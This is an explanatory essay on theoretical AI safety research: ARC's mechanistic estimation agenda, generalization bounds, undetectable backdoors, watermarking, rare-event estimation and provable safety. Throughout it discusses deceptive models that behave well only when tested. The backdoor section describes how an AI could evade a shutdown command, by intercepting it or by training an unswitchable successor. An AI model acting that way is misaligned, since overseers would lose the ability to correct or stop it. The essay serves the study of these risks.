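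The theorem requires zero biases, inputs of equal length and no input that is a multiple of another. Its proof also relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. Even then, the remaining dependence between a network's outputs shrinks only as a power of the network's size, whereas for random reversible circuits it shrinks exponentially. The theorem also covers a fixed set of inputs, while the conjecture involves exponentially many. Moving the toy model closer to real networks made it harder to show that the supposed coincidence is rare.

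The property isn't rare in the version of the conjecture printed in the paper. Dunbar and Aaronson give their network *n* input bits, where Aaronson's talk has 2*n*. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs then has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an all-negative output. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input, purely by luck. The conjecture requires a verifier to accept all of these and reject 99% of random networks, which is impossible. Doubling the number of input bits reduces the chance that a random network has no such input to e^(−2ⁿ). Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, has accepted the principle behind this objection for the circuit version. Hilton thinks ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out not to be rare.

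### "Obama" after "Barack"

Unlike random networks, trained networks have learned from the world. Matolcsi's example is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which continues the word "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and the history that led up to it, none of which is inside the network. Someone explaining GPT-2 can simply treat it as a fact about the training text that "Obama" usually followed "Barack". ARC calls such facts empirical regularities.

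If some facts need no explanation, someone has to decide which ones. Matolcsi knew of no rule that would exempt "Obama follows Barack" but require an explanation for "the model behaves nicely when asked". If a model behaved nicely in every test where the prompt asked it to, that could also be accepted as an empirical regularity. But a deceptive model would show the same regularity, so an explanation that stopped there would be useless for the purpose that led ARC to want one.

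While Matolcsi was at ARC, it hoped to manage without such a rule. A program would search for explanations during training, with a compute budget equal to some percentage of the training compute, and a score would reward it for explaining the important things first. Matolcsi calls the difficulty of designing this score a problem of capacity allocation. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and use both facts, without having a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. If the score rewards such connections, the program may use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, and have no compute left to look for deception. If the score doesn't reward them, the program may never discover that the model behaves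 well because it is seeking power and predicts that good behaviour will help.

ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes. A weaker, trusted model, given plenty of time, would evaluate each action of the stronger model. The program would then trace that evaluation back to the relevant parts of the stronger model and concentrate its effort there. ARC had no method for the tracing.

One defence of the plan is that ordinary training already allocates capacity. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a language model's weights, reduces prediction error and in doing so gets the model to memorise "Obama" but find a general rule for falling fruit, without anyone specifying which to do. A good score might allocate capacity among explanations in the same way. Matolcsi objected that training favours whatever improves performance, whereas the search for explanations has to uncover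 scheming even when it makes no difference to performance, without using capacity on the countless other things that make no difference either. I find no answer to this in the defence, which relies on the score working like training.

He had a related worry about explanations that refer to goals. People often rely on these, as when you expect a shop to have food on its shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. You don't need to know where they buy the food. An explanation of a complicated AI system will probably need similar steps. But "a very competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. With too many steps like this, ARC would again face ELK's original problem of telling those two cases apart.

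ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied in the comments in 2026, after returning to ARC as executive director. ARC now intends to explain everything computational about a network and to take only facts about the data as given.

Christiano illustrates the change with chess. In 2025 ARC was prepared to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact. He concedes that this was alarming, because "the model tells the truth" could then be a brute fact too. Under the new rule, ARC has to derive the value of a queen. It should be able to work out, from the computation alone, how much less often a model beats a given opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out many games.

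He thinks this also removes most of the capacity problem. A network with a trillion parameters can have an explanation of roughly the same size, which describes the structure that training has built and leaves out the endless unimportant details. Nobody has to rank those details in advance, because the program that uses the explanation works one out when a question depends on it. The program becomes more accurate with more computing time.

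Christiano prefers simple facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack", for example, corresponds to a tiny set of parameters. By contrast, "This model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact about the world, and it has to follow from something simpler. This preference comes close to the rule that Matolcsi could not find, although it is a matter of degree.

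ARC's 2026 overview gives a reason for treating the model and the data differently. Gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and may have optimised them to fool people, but nothing has optimised the facts of nature in this way. Researchers can therefore learn about the data from samples while refusing to trust samples of the model's behaviour. The argument works well for data about natural objects such as apples and the Moon, but less well when another AI system wrote the training text or the model's own actions produced the data, because an optimised system then shaped the data too. ARC could try to explain that system as well, but the same question would arise about its training data.

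Christiano admits that the new rule makes the agenda look much more ambitious. The difficulty now comes at an earlier step, where ARC must explain all of a network's computation instead of a well-chosen part. He also says that facts about the data have received less attention than the rest, though he feels fairly good about them.

### Does the difficulty survive in the toy?

A simplification is justified if it preserves the difficulty that motivated the work. ARC's circuits do this in one respect. The original difficulty was that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against rare catastrophes. With *n* = 100, a tester who feeds a random reversible circuit inputs ending in a hundred zeros would need about 10³⁰ tries to see one bad output. In practice, the tester could distinguish this circuit from one with no bad outputs only by examining their internal structure. ARC's first version had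 lost this difficulty because a few random inputs were enough to tell the circuits apart, and ARC was right to drop it.

The formalization leaves out the difficulty Matolcsi cares about. A random circuit has no training data, so it has no empirical regularities, and nothing has optimised it to look good.

ARC acknowledges the gap with an analogy to proof by induction, which means proving a statement for a first case (the base case) and then showing that each case implies the next (the inductive step). ARC can analyse random networks more efficiently than by sampling, and its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents these results as part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

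The analogy is fair about the order of work, but a base case alone is little evidence for the rest. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, but not for 40. Networks also call for caution because ARC's method assumes that the signals inside them are roughly Gaussian and then tracks small deviations, while training can make other deviations important. A deceptive strategy, if there is one, would be a product of that training.

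In mathematics, an obstruction is a known reason why a whole family of methods cannot reach a goal. One complaint about alignment research is that much of it uses toy settings that leave out the known obstructions. A toy setting that lacks an essential part of the original can also mislead. For example, deception depends on how neurons work together, so someone who studied them one at a time would never find it. ARC has responded to the obstruction from scrambled programs, at least on paper, with its plan to watch the training. It has postponed dealing with the obstruction from empirical regularities.

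Postponing it is reasonable if the easier problem can show early that the plan fails. If ARC cannot explain networks in purely computational settings, it need not work out what to do about "Obama". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

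Success on the easier problem would not count for much unless it involved trained networks. ARC has worked on small networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. This task is fully defined, and an exact explanation of the networks is possible at least in principle. Matolcsi has said that he would be surprised, and would have hope for realistic cases, if one method could explain several such networks, each trained on a different task. In its overview, ARC acknowledges that its researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, meaning one with structure to identify and describe.

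## When a theorem says something about a real model

A correct theorem may give developers no information about the model they are working on, for four common reasons. Its bound may be vacuous. It may be asymptotic and give no figure for a network of any particular size. It may assume random weights, while the networks companies release have trained ones. Or it may establish a formal property that isn't the one people want.

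The chatbot testers' calculation avoids three of these problems. Its upper bound of 0.1% rules out most possible values, it applies at exactly 3,000 requests, and it holds for any weights because the testers never look inside the chatbot. Its weakness is that the property it bounds concerns the testers' requests, while the company wants to know about its customers' requests.

### Generalization bounds

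A generalization bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The simplest kind starts with one model, fixed in advance, whose loss on any document lies between 0 and 1. The chance that its true average loss exceeds its average on *N* independent documents by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*Nt*²). But training selects the model after the documents are in, so the bound has to cover every model that training could have selected. If there are |*H*| of them, the chance that any of them is off by more than *t* is at most |*H*| times as large. Set that chance to δ, solve for *t*, and with probability 1 − δ

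true loss ≤ training loss + √((ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*N*).

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) builds on a bound of this form. We can apply the basic bound to the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. At 16 bits each, the weights can take about 2 to the power of 2 billion different settings, so ln |*H*| is about 1.4 billion. OpenAI trained the model on about 8 million web documents, which makes the square root about 9.3. The bound therefore guarantees only that the true loss is at most 9.3 above the training loss, which is vacuous because the loss can't exceed 1.

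Changing the confidence level makes no practical difference here, because at 95% confidence ln(1/δ) adds only 3 to 1.4 billion. Only a shorter description of the model would help. Bringing the square root down to 0.5 would require describing GPT-2 in about 5.8 million bits, or a twentieth of a bit per weight.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) achieved compression on this scale by restricting training to a small number of directions in weight space, so that a short code could specify the trained model. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. But the bounds became vacuous again at billions of parameters. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) also pointed out that models compressed this much write poor text. They counted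 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents, which made *N* far larger, and got a non-vacuous bound for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model in practical use.

Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the simple formula no longer applies. The replacement uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step depends on earlier ones. It compares the model's loss with its expected loss if someone redrew each token after the same preceding text. This guarantee is weaker than one about new documents.

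*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) claims the best recent bounds for billion-parameter models. Its method describes a model by how it learned. A student model proposes samples of text from its own distribution, using a random seed that the sender and receiver share. A stronger teacher model accepts one of the samples, and the student trains on it. The sender records only which proposal the teacher accepted. Where the two models already agree, this record takes almost no bits, because the teacher accepts an early proposal. The receiver can repeat the student's whole training from these records without access to the teacher.

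The length of the code depends on how much the teacher and student disagreed along the way, and hardly at all on the number of weights. For models trained to make the best use of a fixed computing budget, Qiu and colleagues reduce it to about one bit per parameter, compared with about four for good compression of the finished weights. Such models typically train on around 20 tokens per parameter. With tokens as the data points, the simple formula would allow a gap of up to 0.26 at four bits per parameter and 0.13 at one bit. Qiu and colleagues use different mathematics for their own bound, so these figures only indicate the scale. They also find that the bound tightens as models grow, the opposite of what one would expect from counting weights.

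The guarantee covers the student, which is an approximate copy of the teacher, but the student's loss stays close to the teacher's. A larger problem for alignment is that the loss measures only how well the model predicts text like its training text. A model that predicted web text perfectly would also predict the web's bomb-making instructions perfectly. Even if researchers reduced the gap to zero, a company would still not know whether its chatbot helps people build weapons.

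### Undetectable but not unremovable

Cryptography offers another example of a theorem about the wrong property. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor in some simple kinds of machine learning model, so that a secret input makes the model do whatever the person who trained it wants. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one can feasibly detect the backdoor, even with access to all the weights.

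Aaronson proposed using this for safety by training a powerful AI with a secret command that shuts it down. Even if the AI suspected that the command existed and could edit its own weights, it couldn't find the command to delete it.

By 2025 Aaronson had seen that this isn't enough. An AI that couldn't find its off-switch could still wrap itself in a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown and substitutes some other action. It could also train a second AI with the same goals and no off-switch. The proof covers detection, whereas the developers need a backdoor that the AI can't get rid of, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of that. Aaronson suggests looking for backdoors that a model could remove only by giving up capabilities it wants to keep. (He adds that other researchers have since found technical problems with the 2022 paper, so even the claim about detection needs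 more work.)

### Watermarking

Aaronson's watermark avoids most of these difficulties because its theorem is about software that the designer writes. A language model's network computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate program, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme changes only where the sampler gets its random numbers.

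At each step, a pseudorandom function takes a secret key, the last few tokens and a candidate for the next token, and returns a number *r* between 0 and 1. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random. For each candidate, the sampler computes *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives that candidate, and chooses the candidate with the highest result.

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens, and their values of *r* are 0.5 and 0.8. The first token gets a score of 0.5^(1/0.7), or 0.37, and the second gets 0.8^(1/0.3), or 0.48. The sampler chooses the second token, although the network assigned the first a higher probability.

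Across many contexts, the second token is still chosen exactly 30% of the time. If *r* is uniformly random, then −ln *r* is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens once per minute on average. Dividing by *p* gives the waiting time for an event with rate *p*, so the token with the highest *r*^(1/*p*) is the one with the shortest wait. Among independent events with different rates, each comes first with a probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of the rates. The rates here are the network's probabilities, which add up to 1, so each token is chosen with probability *p*. The watermark therefore doesn't lower the quality of the text, which Aaronson says people found counterintuitive.

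To test a document, someone with the key recomputes *r* for each token and adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)). In text from any other source, *r* is uniformly random and each token adds 1 on average. The sampler tends to pick tokens with high *r*, so its text scores higher, averaging about 1.45 per token for choices like the one above. After 100 such choices, watermarked text scores about 145, while other text scores about 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

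Many choices in real text are less open than this. If the network gives one token a probability of 1, the sampler picks that token whatever its *r* is, so the choice adds nothing to the signal. Aaronson proved an upper bound on how many tokens a detector needs for a given level of confidence, as a function of the average entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of the network's choices. OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a working prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough.

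This theorem gives a useful number for texts of ordinary length. It also holds for trained networks, whatever their weights, because the proof uses only the network's probabilities, which the sampler can access. The designer doesn't need to explain how the network produces them.

The proof still has assumptions. The values of *r* have to look random, but they repeat whenever the same few tokens do, so repeated passages add less evidence than their length suggests. The designer also has to control the sampler, which a company does when it runs the model on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run them with an ordinary sampler.

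Predictable text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, can't be watermarked. Light editing does little damage to a watermark, since each changed word affects only the few terms of the sum that depend on it. Thorough rewriting, such as translation or paraphrase by another program, removes the signal. The theorem doesn't cover whether a student came up with the ideas in an essay, which a teacher may want to know. Aaronson would like a watermark at the level of ideas, but says that researchers first have to work out what that means formally.

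OpenAI never deployed the scheme, even though the proof showed that a watermark would work without making the text worse. According to Aaronson, the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor. He says that Google DeepMind has deployed something "extremely similar" in its Gemini models as part of SynthID, its watermarking system, but that by late 2025 it had given few people access to the detector.

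### Estimating what sampling cannot see

Work on watermarking can treat the network as a source of probabilities and ignore what happens inside, but someone who wants to know whether a model will ever do something catastrophic can't ignore it. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a model fails less than once in a billion requests would take three billion tests without a failure, and a company may serve more requests than that.

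Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating very small probabilities without running the huge number of tests that sampling would need. Given a network, a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate the probability that the output has the property. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the problem and suggested using it against deceptive alignment. The inputs would come from a distribution broad enough to give some probability, however tiny, to anything the model might see in use. A reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe would then include cases in which the model detects that it isn't being tested, even if no test ever hit one. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident.

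Their experiments were much more modest, using three transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. They fed these models random strings of tokens from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code and Spanish words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They picked tokens whose true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the network only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

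Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Suppose an output occurs on one input in a million, and a tester draws from a distribution that makes those inputs 10,000 times as common. The output now appears about once in a hundred draws, and the tester counts each appearance as one ten-thousandth of a hit. The estimate is still correct on average, and the tester needs far fewer draws.

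The method closest to ARC's theory, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), doesn't look for such inputs. It records the signals in the network's last layer on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts, one that pushes towards the rare token and one with everything else. It chooses the split so that the parts are uncorrelated, treats them as if they were independent, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, this yields about 4.3 billion artificial records, enough to contain events with a probability of one in a billion.

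Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, a more sophisticated kind of testing, beat the theory-inspired QLD. Wu and Hilton remained interested in QLD for two reasons. First, training a model to lower the importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Second, some rare outputs are impossible to find by searching. If a network computed a cryptographic hash, the tiny probability of each output would be easy to work out, but nobody could feasibly find an input that produced a chosen output.

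The ranking is less secure than it looked. Wu and Hilton penalized an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have the true probabilities in a real application, since the methods are supposed to find them.

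They repeated the test without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned zero. QLD always gave a nonzero estimate, but it was usually too high, especially for the rarest events. They also tried their own method, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, just as a one-in-a-million chance can be made up of six one-in-ten chances in a row. Under a score that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, their method beat all the older ones on two of the three networks and tied with QLD on the third. Under scores that penalize underestimates heavily, QLD did better than their method.

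A safety team would probably care most about underestimates, because an estimate of zero looks like good news. QLD's errors are at least overestimates, but they come from a false assumption of independence and could be underestimates in another network. The reference values have errors too. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain about four hits, so the "true" value could easily be off by half. These results also cover only single tokens from small networks given random strings, whereas the catastrophes people worry about would take many steps.

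### The matching sampling principle

Assuming independence can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate the probability of a rare event, but the estimate is reliable only if there is good reason to believe the assumption. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three separate conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe the catastrophe, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition, and multiplying the three gives the probability of the catastrophe. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than that estimate.

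ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that such knowledge is always available in a usable form. It makes precise the goal of predicting a network's output from its weights at least as well as sampling does. Let *M* be a network with weights θ that receives a question *c* and a random input *x*. For every type of network, the conjecture claims that there is an estimator *G*, and for all weights θ an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that for every error level ε:

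- *G* takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² inputs;
- on average over random questions, (*G* − E[*M*])² is at most ε² times the variance of *M*, where the average E[*M*] and the variance are over *x*;
- *G* is mechanistic.

The limit in the second condition is the expected squared error of sampling. ARC illustrates the last condition with an estimator whose explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0. The estimator then checks a hundred inputs, and the network outputs 1 on each of them. Someone using samples would conclude that the average is near 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those hundred inputs and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest, because it has no explanation for why the others would be similar.

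That sounds perverse, and it shows how much the explanation has to supply. ARC's argument that it can do so rests on the belief that striking coincidences have reasons. Suppose a circuit seems to output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples will reveal the difference. It could arise because parts of the circuit share inputs, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. Then there is no deeper reason to describe, but if the explanation identifies the ten bits, an estimator can check every combination. In either case, sampling does better only if the explanation has missed something.

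The conjecture covers every possible setting of the weights. ARC expects that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit, but nobody has proved either claim.

### Cumulant propagation on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. (This is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, who was Hilton's coauthor in 2024.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular MLP with random weights over Gaussian inputs.

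Their method, cumulant propagation, summarizes a distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulant of a signal is its mean and the second is its variance. The higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. Joint cumulants, such as covariance, describe how several signals vary together.

If a Gaussian signal with mean 0 and variance 1 enters a single ReLU unit, the mean of the output is 1/√(2π), as before. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by 0.006, while the formula is exact and takes almost no computation. In the next layer, each unit adds up signals from many others, so its input is nearly Gaussian and almost the same calculation applies. But the small departures from a Gaussian accumulate, so the algorithm tracks them layer by layer, using cumulants up to some order *K*. In a wide network with *n* units per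 layer, the squared error shrinks like 1/*n*^*K*.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², and each run takes about *n*² operations, so the total is of order *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only order *n*/ε². The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed, that the activation functions are polynomials, and that ε² is no larger than about 1/*n*². The result is asymptotic, so for any fixed depth the algorithm takes fewer operations than sampling once the network is wide enough, but the theorem doesn't give the width required.

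The researchers had to run the algorithm to find out how well it worked at a width of 256 with ReLU units. The best versions did better than sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. The Alignment Research Center reports that in some of the four-layer cases, the algorithm matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. The theorem also covers eight layers, but apparently only at greater widths.

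The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, even when it used fewer operations, because a small part of the arithmetic took up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues made no serious attempt to fix this, but they expect that better code would. They may be right, but for now someone who only wants the average output of one of these networks might do better to sample it.

The error analysis showed that the obvious version of the algorithm mishandles cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, and it suggested two corrections. When the researchers removed the corrections, the error no longer shrank with network width, as the analysis had predicted.

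The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network to output whether a value exceeded a high threshold, and gave the algorithm about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities around 1 in 600,000, which so few samples would almost certainly miss, its typical error was under 30% of the true value. QLD had done worse than importance sampling on a similar task, but those networks had been trained on real text and code.

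These results are all for random weights. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one without running either network on a sample. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates got worse as training moved the small network's weights away from random values.

In its 2025 account of the principle, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, whose only trained weights came after that layer. Cumulant propagation is no longer reliable for these networks. ARC's replacement method takes a description of the important departures from a Gaussian as part of the explanation, then sums an infinite series based on that description. ARC could compute this sum only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

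Real language models present a further difficulty. The calculation starts from the formula for a Gaussian, but nobody has a formula for the text that people type into a chatbot, only examples of it. ARC believes that if it could overcome these obstacles, it could catch a deceptive model during training, even if the model behaved well on every training input.

### A trained network with 432 parameters

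The random networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256 have 327,680 weights. ARC has also published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, including the ones that find the second-largest number in a list. One of these reads ten numbers, one at a time, and has 432 parameters: 16 to read the input, 256 to update its 16 internal signals, and 160 to produce the answer.

ARC released this network without a full explanation of how it works. The random networks have about 750 times as many weights, but this one was trained, and no theorem guarantees that the departures its estimators ignore will be small here. Anyone with a laptop can run the network on a million random lists and measure its accuracy to within about 0.05 percentage points. To meet the matching sampling principle, an estimator would have to predict that accuracy equally well, in about the same time, from the 432 parameters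 and a short explanation.

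## Whether only theory can give worst-case assurance

An estimator that predicted the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network would still give only an estimate. Some researchers want a proof before anyone relies on a system that could do great damage. Their argument goes like this:

- Tests only sample a model's behaviour.
- A failure that is rare, or that a model deliberately hides, can escape any sample a developer can afford.
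- A proof covers every case in its class.
- Therefore only a proof can give worst-case assurance.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument. One of their examples is ChatGPT. Testers evaluated it in detail for several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

### What clean tests leave open

By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 independent tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. If people use the model a billion times, that bound allows up to 300,000 failures. The real number may be much lower, but 10,000 tests are too few to show that. A model that fails once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing all of them, and would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. A company could tolerate that many failures if they were rude replies, but not if they were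 working instructions for a biological weapon.

Besides random tests, companies use red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A good red-teamer can find in an afternoon failures that random prompts would miss for years. But if red-teamers find nothing, no simple formula gives an upper bound on the model's failure rate, because the 3/*n* rule assumes random draws. Their result shows only that any problem is hard for them to find, and as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, an attacker may be better at finding it.

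All of this assumes that people will use the model roughly as the testers did. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is uncertain because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. The larger problem is that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Traffic would then differ from the conditions in the test, and a ten-million-mile test would have the same problem.

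Aaronson has suggested seeing the whole alignment problem as one of out-of-distribution generalization, which means behaving well on inputs unlike those in training. He wonders whether current models often manage this because of sparsity, or because training favours rules that leave a wide margin between the examples on either side of a boundary. No theorems back either idea, so his framing strengthens the complaint about tests but offers nothing to replace them.

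### Proofs about every prompt

A proof about every possible prompt would not need the model to generalize. The set of all prompts up to a certain length is easy to define. It includes the requests in Polish that the chatbot testers forgot, as well as prompts that look like tests and prompts that don't. Developers would not have to guess what people will type after release. The proof would also hold whether or not the model can recognise a test, the ability that makes deceptive alignment so hard to rule out by experiment.

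Testing can also give worst-case assurance when there are few enough inputs to try them all, because testing every input amounts to a proof. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts that are 1,000 tokens long.

However, many of the statements that developers would like to prove about their models are false, so they can't be proved. If one jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, then "this model never explains how to make a nerve agent" is false, and no advance in mathematics will change that. Someone would first have to build a model without jailbreaks. ChatGPT could not have been proved safe a day after its release for the same reason.

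Worst-case guarantees are easy to get for properties that a short program can check. A company could add a program that deletes every sixteen-digit number from its chatbot's replies, and then prove, without analyzing the network, that no reply will ever contain one. But the chatbot could still leak a credit card number by spelling it out in words.

Nobody appears to have published a worst-case guarantee for any frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) covering the behaviours that worry people most, such as deception or help with weapons. Most formal proofs about neural networks concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input won't change the output. Proofs about a network's behaviour over all its inputs exist only for very small networks.

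### Compact proofs of small transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer and, going by its dimensions, 8,320 parameters. On average, they gave the right answer for 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible lists.

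The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number in a list. A network gives each number a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. It then copies the number with the most weight. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 37, the 40 gets about 41 times as much weight, so the network answers 40.

Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to write shorter proofs. The longest proof, which doesn't use the explanation, runs the network on every list. A much shorter one runs it only on lists with at most three different numbers. Take the list 5, 40, 12, 9, whose largest number is 40 and whose last number is 9. They proved that if the network answers 40 on every list that ends in 9 and uses only 40, 9 and 5, or only 40, 9 and 12, then it also answers 40 on the original list. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million.

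The shortest proofs use the whole explanation and don't check even these simpler lists one at a time. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does the greatest possible damage.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Lists the network might get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 13,000 (known errors) |
| Check lists of up to three numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% | about 790,000 |
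| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 5 million |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks. The shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 70% for networks that are almost always right. Without two mathematical tricks that the researchers devised to limit how much shortening a proof weakens its guarantee, some of the short proofs guaranteed only 0.0003%, which is correct but vacuous.

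Gross and colleagues blame errors that build up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which can shift the network's score for an answer by 0.001. If their signs are random, together they typically shift it by about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which would shift it by 10. The gap widens when the errors also multiply from one part of the network to the next. In one case, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

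The researchers suspect there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. ARC, which funded the project, has gone in that direction with its mechanistic estimates, which are neither proofs nor samples.

Even the 95.31% figure describes average accuracy. The proof does certify individual lists, so someone who used the network only on those would have a worst-case guarantee. But an attacker who could choose any list would pick one of the 790,000 that the proof doesn't certify. Testing the network on 10,000 random lists would estimate its average accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points. Unlike a sample, the proof can't be wrong through bad luck, but that is a small advantage when the distribution of inputs is known.

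*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two follow-up papers that use the method, and presents it as a way to grade explanations of networks. A better explanation allows a shorter proof and a tighter bound. Grading explanations seems a more realistic use than certifying a product, because the smallest GPT-2 has about 15,000 times as many parameters as these transformers, and nobody has specified its task as clearly as "find the largest number".

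### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about much larger systems, and they plan to get them by analysing more than the network itself. They define a "guaranteed safe" AI system as one that has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

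Suppose an AI system controls part of a power grid. The world model would contain the equations for current in the lines and the ranges within which demand and sunshine can vary. The specification might require that the chance of a blackout in any year stay below one in 10,000. The verifier would have to show that the AI system meets this target in every situation the world model allows. Where the engineers are unsure, they can make the world model more pessimistic, for example by allowing demand to rise 20% above its record. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this caution wherever feasible.

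A proof of this sort would still give no worst-case assurance if the world model left out a cyberattack on the grid's sensors. But the model's assumptions would be written down, so an outside engineer could notice the omission. In ordinary testing, the testers' assumptions about future use are often unclear, sometimes even to the testers themselves.

Their definition is broader than the word "guaranteed" suggests. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always obeys its specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. If neither is possible, it can be an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate as computing power grows, though a company with a fixed computing budget might learn little from an asymptotic result.

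Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges to show what theory can do for safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Later, as the theory of civil engineering deepened, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The example supports theory in general better than it supports worst-case proof, because bridge engineers calculate the loads they expect, test their materials and add a margin for error, without proving that a bridge will survive everything.

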